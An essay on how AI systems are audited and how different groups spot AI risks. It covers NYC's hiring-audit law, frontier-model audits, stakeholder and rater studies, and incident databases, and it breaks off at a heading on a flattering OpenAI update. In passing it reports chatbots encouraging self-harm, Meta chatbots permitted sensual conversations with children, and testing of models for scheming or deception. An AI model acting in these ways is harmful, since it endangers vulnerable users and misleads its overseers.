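Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the study. Honest audits reduced harm because someone with power acted on them, and an AI audit published on a company's website may not reach anyone with that power.

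The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. But the changes also depend on each other. A central fund would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment without re-checks would still allow bribes.

Who pays the auditor had a much smaller effect in a study of factory inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 audits in 66 countries, in which one large auditing company checked suppliers against the labour codes of the brands that bought from them. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did.

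The result may differ from Gujarat's because suppliers had little choice of auditor even when they paid, since the brands nearly always decided who would pay. If that explanation is right, letting an organisation choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay, and a rule that changes only who pays would help less than expected.

Short and colleagues also found that the auditors themselves made a difference:

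- Teams that included someone who had audited the same supplier before reported 4% fewer violations.
- All-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.
- Training in auditing helped a little. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven extra courses reported about one more violation, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

The comparisons are fairly reliable because they follow the same suppliers over time, and the auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. However, nobody repeated the inspections, so the study can't show whether women noticed more violations or recorded more of what they noticed. A report that lists more violations isn't necessarily more accurate, but missing violations seems more dangerous than reporting false ones. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard,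 and a few weeks later a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

An auditor who is independent of the client is still influenced by their own background. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’* describes the consultancy BSR's analysis of factory audits, in which only 935 of 235,000 recorded problems specifically concerned gender. Women in those factories probably had more problems of their own than the audits recorded.

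### New York's hiring law

New York City provides the fullest test of compulsory AI audits. Under its Local Law 144, employers may not use software that scores or screens people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

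The audit centres on one calculation, the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 satisfies this law by publishing the number, though it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

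For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no report broke the law, used a tool outside the law's scope or used no tool at all, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and one of them can decide that it needs no audit.

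Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Some employers may have commissioned an audit and withheld it because they disliked the result. If so, the published audits would make the tools look better than they generally are.

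*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reviews every published audit the team could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Many of the other results are hard to trust, because 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

In the hiring example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 250 = 18%, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. If all 50 were women the tool advanced, the rate would be 95 ÷ 250 = 38%, and the tool would favour women. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is improbable. When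 they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The law lets auditors invent test data when real data are too scarce. Some used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants, which does not test the hiring tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. One auditor awarded passes on various standards, and the researchers found no published case of it failing anyone.

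These practices are possible partly because the city's rules, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer who can choose among auditors can therefore also choose among methods.

New York City did little to check the audits published under its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible department found one problem in 32 audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline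 about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

New York City has a similar problem with its own AI. City & State (2026) reported in August on another audit, in which the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

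Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. That seems right, but it is a criticism of this law more than of external audits. New York repeated much of what had gone wrong in Gujarat. The inspected party chose and paid the auditor, and nobody routinely repeated the measurements. New York's law also had two flaws that Gujarat had largely avoided. It set no penalty for a bad result, and it let employers decide whether they needed an audit. There is no evidence that New York's auditors lied as Gujarat's did, but the loose rules gave them little reason to.

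### Audits of the newest systems

The companies with the most advanced models already use outside examiners for some purposes. Gomez and colleagues cite METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities; Apollo Research, which tests whether they scheme or deceive; and Irregular, which tests their hacking skills. Companies also pay to have their information security certified. But there is little evidence that outsiders check whether managers follow the company's own safety framework, and they seldom examine how staff use a powerful model before its release.

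In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. It will need the companies to cooperate, or a law that makes them. European Union law already requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users to undergo an independent audit every year. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting to the board, but they may give the job to their own staff.

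Gomez and colleagues therefore concentrate on making internal audit work. They distinguish three kinds of check: those of the model itself, those of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and those of governance (including who may approve a release). Checks of the model reveal dangerous abilities most directly but go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Governance checks are cheaper and stay valid longer. With a major release roughly every 110 days, a company that audited its models once a year could be two or three versions behind by the next audit.

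They favour a mixed team in which the company's chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access their task requires. An outsider might read the most sensitive material in a secure room and take nothing away. This would answer much of the objection that information about some dangers is too risky to share. The arrangement does less to make the audit independent, since the findings go to a board that may want the release as much as the chief executive does. Publishing at least a summary would help, as would letting the outside specialists go to a regulator if the board ignored them.

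Another gap is in audits of how a model works with the systems an organisation connects it to. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examined how the parts of a system work together, and found 58. Almost two thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. About a third of the 58 concerned healthcare and 12% concerned hiring, while general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together made up 29%. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses two years of rapid growth, but the shortage was so severe that it probably persists.

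Davis and colleagues begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. Aircraft certification normally requires evidence from the level at which a fault could occur, so a danger that arises from the whole system requires testing the whole system.

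AI usage rules govern both a model and the setting in which people use it. A hospital's rule, for example, covers the model, the screen that shows its warnings and the nurse who has four minutes to read them. Even an excellent audit of the model alone could miss that nobody opens that screen during the night shift. To find this fault, an auditor would have to spend a night on the ward, or at least talk to somebody who had.

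### Risks that the standard leaves out

An auditor compares something with a standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who do this work, shows how this is done for the New York law. The auditor turns the law's requirements into a list of criteria and checks the tool against each one. With a fixed list, two competent auditors should reach the same answer, and the client can't talk either of them out of it. But a tool can pass while doing harm that the list doesn't cover.

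New York's Local Law 144 requires audits to cover sex and race, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read reported only the required categories. Yet according to Wright and colleagues, the first American case of algorithmic hiring bias involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. The case ended in a settlement with the federal regulator in 2023. An auditor could have followed Local Law 144 perfectly without reporting that problem. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

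Some auditors know this. The framework itself warns that a purely mathematical view of bias can't capture its effects or prevent discrimination. But an auditor who offers to look for more than the law requires will charge more than a competitor who doesn't, and will give the client more bad news. That makes the offer hard to sell when employers choose their own auditors.

Researchers narrow their focus in the same way, to some extent. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of language models' decisions examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and that regulation also targets specified uses. It cites earlier work showing that discovering new harms gets too little attention. Those settings deserve scrutiny, but a standard written around them will offer little guidance on an AI system that treats people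 badly in a less obvious setting.

Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this limit because they had no standard to follow. They chose the comparison themselves, based partly on Buolamwini's experience in front of a camera. Open-ended searches like this find problems that checklists miss, but they are harder to turn into rules. They have no pass mark, two teams may look in different places, and a company can reasonably complain that it did not know what it had to achieve.

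Letting auditors also write the standard would not solve the problem. They would be tempted to include whatever they can measure cheaply and sell repeatedly, and nobody independent would be left to test whether the standard was any good. Auditors have a better claim to check AI usage rules, and to report where those rules fail, than to draft them alone. An organisation could require its auditor to record any serious harm noticed during the work, whether or not a criterion covers it, and could then send those notes to the people who revise the rules.

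## Whether people in different positions see different risks

Executives, staff, auditors and affected members of the public can all point to risks that others overlooked. If those examples reflect a pattern, a rule written by one group will have blind spots, meaning risks that the group regularly fails to list because of its position.

Two groups can also list the same risks but rank them differently. The benefit claimants and non-claimants disagreed in this way when they weighed speed against wrongful refusals. Allegheny County's screeners, by contrast, noticed wrong scores that the tool's designers had missed. An organisation can fill gaps like that by asking more people, but somebody has to settle a disagreement about ranking even after each group has seen the other's list.

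### Estimating the risks that nobody has listed

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same reasoning in code inspections since the early 1990s. Two reviewers look for faults separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults remain.

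Suppose a hospital's managers list 30 risks of a new AI system, its nurses list 20, and 6 appear on both lists. The nurses found 6 of the managers' 30, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the risks there are, their 20 risks imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ risks on both = 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

Together the two groups have found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 risks, so about 56 of the estimated 100 have yet to be found. If the overlap were 18 instead of 6, the estimated total would be 33, and the groups would already have found 32 of them. A larger overlap therefore suggests that the search is closer to finished.

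The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that a risk on the managers' list is no more likely than any other to appear on the nurses' list. Shared training breaks this assumption. If both groups had taken the same course on data protection, they might share 15 risks. The estimate would fall to 40, and the hospital would think it had only 5 left to find, although the true number might still be 56 or more. Obvious risks also lower the estimate, because everyone lists them.

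The formula can also overestimate the total. If nurses considered only the ward and managers only the contract, their lists might share a single risk, and the formula would give an absurd total of 600. The result is better treated as a warning that risks may be missing than as a count of them. The method also requires people to write their lists separately, which rules out the usual workshop where everyone calls out ideas for one whiteboard.

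### Three lists about AI in the news

*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) has data for a rough version of this calculation. The researchers asked people in the European Union to write a short story about how generative AI might harm the news within five years, then sorted the harms in the stories into categories. The 119 usable stories came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 technology developers.

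The stories by consumers, developers and creators covered 50 categories of risk. Nine appeared in all three groups' stories, including job losses, misinformation and political polarisation, and 20 appeared in only one group's. Only consumers mentioned mental harm or people giving up on the news. Only developers mentioned hacking or losing control of the AI, and only creators worried that readers would be unable to tell journalism from advertising.

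The table applies the formula to each pair of groups.

| | Harms on each list | On both lists | Seen by the pair | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers and developers | 33 and 30 | 17 | 46 | 58 |
| Consumers and creators | 33 and 26 | 14 | 45 | 61 |
| Creators and developers | 26 and 30 | 17 | 39 | 46 |

The method fails in the last row. Applied to only the creators' and developers' lists, it estimates that the two groups missed about seven harms, but consumers named eleven more. The creators' and developers' lists were probably not independent. Of the eight harms that those two groups mentioned and consumers did not, six concerned the quality of journalism, such as clickbait and a lack of fact-checking. People who produce content or software may think more readily about the product than about its effect on the reader.

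These figures should not be relied on too heavily. Participants had to make the main character a member of their own group, which must have made the groups' stories differ more. The gap also depends on how the researchers categorized harms. They counted "hacking", which came from developers, and "cybersecurity", which came from consumers, as two harms. Most importantly, two samples of 35 consumers would also have produced somewhat different lists. The study had no second consumer sample to measure that difference, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between groups comes from their positions.

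### Hong and Page's theorem

Supporters of wider involvement often cite a seemingly decisive mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). People often shorten the result to "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem concerns a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, each of which has a score. A solver starts from one solution and moves to better ones until stuck. A group works like a relay team: when one member gets stuck, another tries to improve on that solution, and they stop when nobody can. Hong and Page make four main assumptions:

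1. All the solvers agree on the scores, and none ever moves to a worse solution.
2. No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
3. Wherever the group gets to short of the best solution, at least one kind of solver in the population can improve on it.
4. One kind of solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a randomly chosen group of a suitable size will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

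The proof depends on the pool being so large that it contains many copies of the best solver. The group of best individuals is then that one solver repeated, and it gets stuck wherever that solver would get stuck alone. A large random group contains every kind of solver, so by the third assumption it always reaches the best solution.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem had almost no mathematical content, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The theorem compares a team of clones with a team that can by definition always make progress, so the clones lose. Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation in which random groups did better than groups of top performers. Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefit of randomness rather than diversity.

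The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulation in 2019, arguing that diversity did explain the random groups' success. Also in 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depended on the kind of problem. Groups of top performers tended to beat the random groups when similar solutions had similar scores and skill on one part of the problem therefore carried over to the rest.

Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that adding a nurse to a committee will improve its rules, but its assumptions help in thinking about when a nurse might. Ten lawyers from the same firm may notice little more than one of them would alone. The third assumption fails if nobody on the committee has the necessary knowledge. Even a varied group of patients won't find a flaw in encryption software unless one of them understands encryption. The first assumption is reasonable for finding risks,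 since most people recognise a risk once somebody points it out. It is much less reasonable for ranking risks, because a claimant and a finance minister may disagree about which outcome is better.

### What the public notices

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) tested which failures ordinary people think of. Each of 960 American adults received one of 24 situations involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The situations covered 12 types of failure, and many came from real incidents. About half of the participants read only the beginning of their situation, such as someone asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what might go wrong.

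Most participants thought of faults they could see in the output. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of the answers, and invented information in 26.7%. They rarely brought up decisions the developer had made earlier, such as where the training data came from or whether to explain the model's limits. They also seldom mentioned malicious use, although it is common in published incidents.

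The set-up may have contributed to this, since participants had to imagine themselves using the chatbot in most of the situations. The sample was also unusual in that 93% already used generative AI. The few non-users brought up data collection more often, and one complained of "the theft of intellectual properties". So even within the general public, users and non-users may notice different risks, and a company that consults only its customers would hear fewer concerns about how it obtained its data.

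The wording of the question also changed the answers. When Li and colleagues asked for opinions about AI's impact in general, the most common worries were lost jobs (12.8%), damage to the environment (11.6%) and a decline in creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). When asked about a specific situation, participants also mentioned injuries, financial losses and legal trouble. Staff who are asked "What worries you about AI?" may therefore list problems for society as a whole. An organisation would get answers it could turn into rules by asking about a specific task, such as a medication round.

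Li and colleagues did not ask developers or executives the same questions, so their study shows that the public missed some risks but not that anyone else would catch them. Specialists would probably catch some, since the researchers took the 12 types of failure from an earlier expert analysis of incidents.

### What experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of experts. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. They did this in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

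If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hardly anyone planning a trivia night with Waso would have thought of such a catastrophe.

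But the experts and the public were closer than this comparison suggests, because much of the apparent difference comes from asking one group about the world and the other about a recipe. The experts also thought that five risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if people took practical precautions. Two of these were environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, which are close to the public's most common general worries.

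The Delphi method is good for ranking risks because it clears up misunderstandings and its anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the rest, but it is poor at finding blind spots. The experts rated 24 risks taken from an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks, so they could not rate any risk missing from all 74. Once they had read one another's reasons, their answers were no longer independent, so their agreement can't be used to estimate what they overlooked.

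The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, but developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch gives the people responsible the wrong incentives. A developer can know that a risk exists and still treat it as less important than meeting a release date.

### What practitioners and the public value

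Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared three groups' priorities by asking each person to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, the researchers had 516 people in a sample matched to the US census, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling training data) and 140 AI practitioners.

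In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also tended to rate the values as less important when judging specific systems, such as one that predicts whether a patient has a disease.

This doesn't fit the stereotype of engineers who care only about performance. Recruitment may partly explain this, because 156 of the original 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people who were already interested in ethics. About half of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with a quarter of the census-matched sample, and Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioners also included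 fewer women and far fewer Black respondents, two groups that rated most of the values as more important, which accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. So some of the difference between the two samples comes from who gets hired rather than from the job itself, and a company could change it by hiring different people.

Respondents who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than other respondents did, although they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. Political views were a better predictor than experience of discrimination. The ratings are some evidence against the idea that suffering a harm makes people rank it higher. Harding and Wylie could reply that a standpoint comes from working out the causes of an experience, which a survey question about discrimination doesn't measure.

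Majorities in all three groups put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency. The groups differed most over whether to prioritize fairness or performance. The census-matched sample was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Who sets the priorities might therefore matter less for an AI usage rule about privacy than for one about acceptable error rates for different groups of people.

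### Who flags an unsafe answer?

AI companies pay people to judge whether a model's output is safe. These raters all see the same material, so they are easier to compare than people who write open-ended lists.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A varied group of 104 Americans rated every conversation, and so did in-house safety experts. The experts disagreed with the majority of the ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority of ordinary raters did in 4%.

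On this evidence, the experts missed much less than the public. But the experts came from the team that defines the guidelines for raters, so they had an advantage in applying them. The comparison also used the crowd's majority view, so it left out dangers that only a minority of raters recognised. If 40 of the 104 raters had called a conversation unsafe, it would still have counted as safe.

A later study of AI-generated images seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images and the prompts used to generate them. These raters considered many images harmful that trained policy raters and two automatic safety filters had passed, especially images showing bias.

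The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose disputed images, favoring those that the original submitter had called unsafe and most of the policy raters had passed, so their sample was full of possible mistakes by the policy raters. They also used the higher of each ordinary rater's two scores, one for harm to the rater and one for harm to others. Trained raters may still tend to miss bias, but the study can't show how much they miss. It also can't separate the effect of training from that of experience, because it has no information on the policy raters' backgrounds.

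The image study is more informative about differences between ordinary raters. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score for personal harm was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest. The gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, so people can allow for other views to some extent.

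Small average gaps can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five ratings. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. That is about 6%, which is enough to matter for a safety filter but too little to suggest that the groups judge images in very different ways. Agreement between individual raters was low overall, so much of the disagreement was between people rather than between demographic groups. Adding one person from each group to a panel therefore doesn't guarantee that the panel will hear that group's typical view.

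Outsiders sometimes see more harm than insiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how people rated hostile comments about their own group with how others rated them. Outsiders rated comments about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A moderation rule written by outsiders could therefore remove speech that the people it is meant to protect don't find harmful. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, but seeing women in the pictures did not explain the difference, so their caution came from something broader than recognising a threat to themselves.

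### Patients, records and complaints

Hospitals provide stronger evidence because researchers there have compared reports of actual harm instead of opinions about possible harm. For *Comparing Patient-Reported Hospital Adverse Events with Medical Record Review*, Joel Weissman and colleagues (2008) interviewed 998 adults recently discharged from hospitals in Massachusetts and examined their medical records. Doctors then used similar methods to decide which interviews and which records described an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by the treatment rather than the illness.

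The interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23% of patients, and the records did so for 11%. The records contained 11 serious events that the hospital could have prevented, and the interviews added another 21 such events. Nine of those 21 developed after the patient had gone home, where nurses could not have recorded them, but the other 12 happened in the hospital.

Patients missed events too. In the study, agreement between interviews and records was only 0.20, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the percentages, this implies that the interviews missed roughly half of the patients whose records showed an event. Some patients had probably forgotten, since the interviews took place 6 to 12 months after discharge, and others may never have known that anything had gone wrong. The sickest patients could not take part. A hospital that replaced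 its records with interviews would still have missed events, though different ones.

Osnat Levtzion-Korach and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems to Assess Patient Safety*, compared more sources at a hospital in Boston. They sorted the reports from five systems into the same categories and found that each emphasised different problems:

- Staff incident reports often concerned identification, especially mislabelled specimens.
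- When senior managers walked round the wards and asked staff about safety, they heard about equipment and supplies.
- Patients' complaints often concerned communication.
- Malpractice claims most often concerned doctors' clinical judgment, and communication was common there too.
- The hospital's risk managers kept a fifth set of reports.

Managers who relied on incident reports alone would have bought better labels but heard little about poor judgment. Besides people's positions, their willingness to report what they see may explain such gaps. A nurse may notice a doctor's bad decision but prefer not to put it on a form, while a broken pump is safe to mention to a visiting executive. The same nurse might answer differently in an anonymous survey. An organisation may therefore be able to fill some gaps by changing how it asks its existing staff about risks.

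Both hospital studies concern harm that had already happened. They are good evidence for drawing on several sources when revising an AI usage rule, but weaker evidence that patients would have foreseen the same problems when the rule was first drafted.

### Can a language model stand in for the missing people?

Asking many groups is slow, so some organisations may want to have a language model play the parts of nurses, patients and regulators. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used one model to generate stakeholders for three AI systems, and a model-based tool to decide which risks applied to each stakeholder. For the fraud detection system, the simulated stakeholders disagreed about 20 of 30 risks. The study doesn't compare them with real customers or fraud analysts, so the disagreement may reflect only the models' assumptions about such people.

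Rastogi and colleagues compared a model's ratings of images with those of human raters. They told the model to rate the images as a member of a particular group would, for example as an older Asian woman. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.23 with those of human raters from that group, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the instruction, the correlation was close to zero. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, and a current one would probably do better.

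When one model plays nine stakeholders, the nine lists are not independent because they all come from the same training, and a much better model would not change that. Agreement between them therefore can't show that the search is nearly complete. The model also lacks information that nobody has written down, such as that nurses copy yesterday's notes when the tablets on the fourth floor lose their connection. Checking whether a simulated nurse has missed something important requires asking real nurses.

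Models can still help people think of risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) used models to simulate stakeholders discussing the risks of a companion chatbot. The study then divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of risks by 45 AI practitioners, and the others from the models' list. The teams given the models' list came up with more risks, particularly ones affecting society as a whole. Real users produced this improvement by working from a better prompt, and Zhou and colleagues present their tool as a complement to consulting people. An organisation that wants to estimate what it has missed should collect people's own lists before showing anyone the model's, because a shared starting point would make the overlap between lists meaningless.

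## What published incidents show about who missed a risk and who noticed it

Published AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, sometimes show what happens after somebody spots a real danger. People's lists of risks show only what they can imagine. Court filings, official inquiries and companies' own accounts of incidents can reveal who wrote or approved a rule, what it left out, who noticed the problem first and whose warning changed anything. These findings depend partly on which cases become public.

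### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send it news articles, court filings and other documents, which human editors turn into records. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. To test this, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

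The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, automates most of its tracking of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gets its news from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles.

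In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. The OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. An article that appears more than four days after an event may enter the monitor as a new incident, and the monitor sometimes includes general stories about a trend, so it hasn't necessarily found six times as much harm. The smaller database avoids some of this double counting but depends on few people. 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

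Both collections depend mainly on the news, so a harm has to pass several filters before anyone can count it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it and keep a record. That record must reach a person who will report it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Differences at each filter multiply. Suppose an outrageous chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a credit-scoring model that unfairly penalises certain postcodes has a 60% chance. The chatbot reply has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of entering the database, and the credit model has a 5% chance (0.6⁶). If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about eleven times as many of the chatbot replies as of the credit models.

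Nobody knows the real percentages, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many spectacular events and too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. They expect it to contain too few cases that affect marginalised groups, happen inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration. For example, if an algorithm reordered a hospital's waiting list without any announcement, most patients on the list would not notice anything unusual.

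Incident databases can miss many cases of harmful chatbot behavior. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that when American users raised the subject of self-harm, chatbots encouraged it or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database contained two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and a bad reply is usually far less serious than the deaths that reach the news. The trend in the database is also misleading, because recorded incidents rose sixfold while the estimated share of self-harm conversations with a bad reply fell. The estimated total number of these conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so that share went from about 60% to 33%.

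Relying on news stories also skews the evidence about who notices risks. If a nurse reports a fault and a manager fixes it the same afternoon, journalists are unlikely to write about it. A collection of news stories will therefore over-represent cases in which the organisation failed to correct itself and an outsider had to step in.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Global News article that carried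 the Reuters report.

Meta's standards included worked examples of conversations with children and prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The authors had therefore identified the risk but put the limit in the wrong place, which is not strictly a blind spot. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, instead said the examples were errors that contradicted the company's policies. If so, several kinds of specialist had approved a long document without catching them.

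Other people had seen the danger earlier. US senator Edward Markey asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and in a letter two years later he complained that the company had disregarded his request (Markey, 2025). Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on internal documents that the state of New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In them, Meta's own safety staff warned that chatbot companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to the companions.

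New Mexico's attorney general alleges that Meta rejected its safety staff's recommendations at Zuckerberg's urging, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the company's generative AI leaders had resisted. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, which quotes the message, adds that Zuckerberg did oppose "explicit" conversations with minors. Meta calls the state's account inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Parties to a lawsuit choose documents that help their case, so the filing is poor evidence about Zuckerberg's reasons, though it is better evidence that some employees raised the danger.

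Questions from Reuters led Meta to remove the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. It had not revised other passages that Reuters pointed out, and it declined to provide the new version of the rules.

### OpenAI's flattering update

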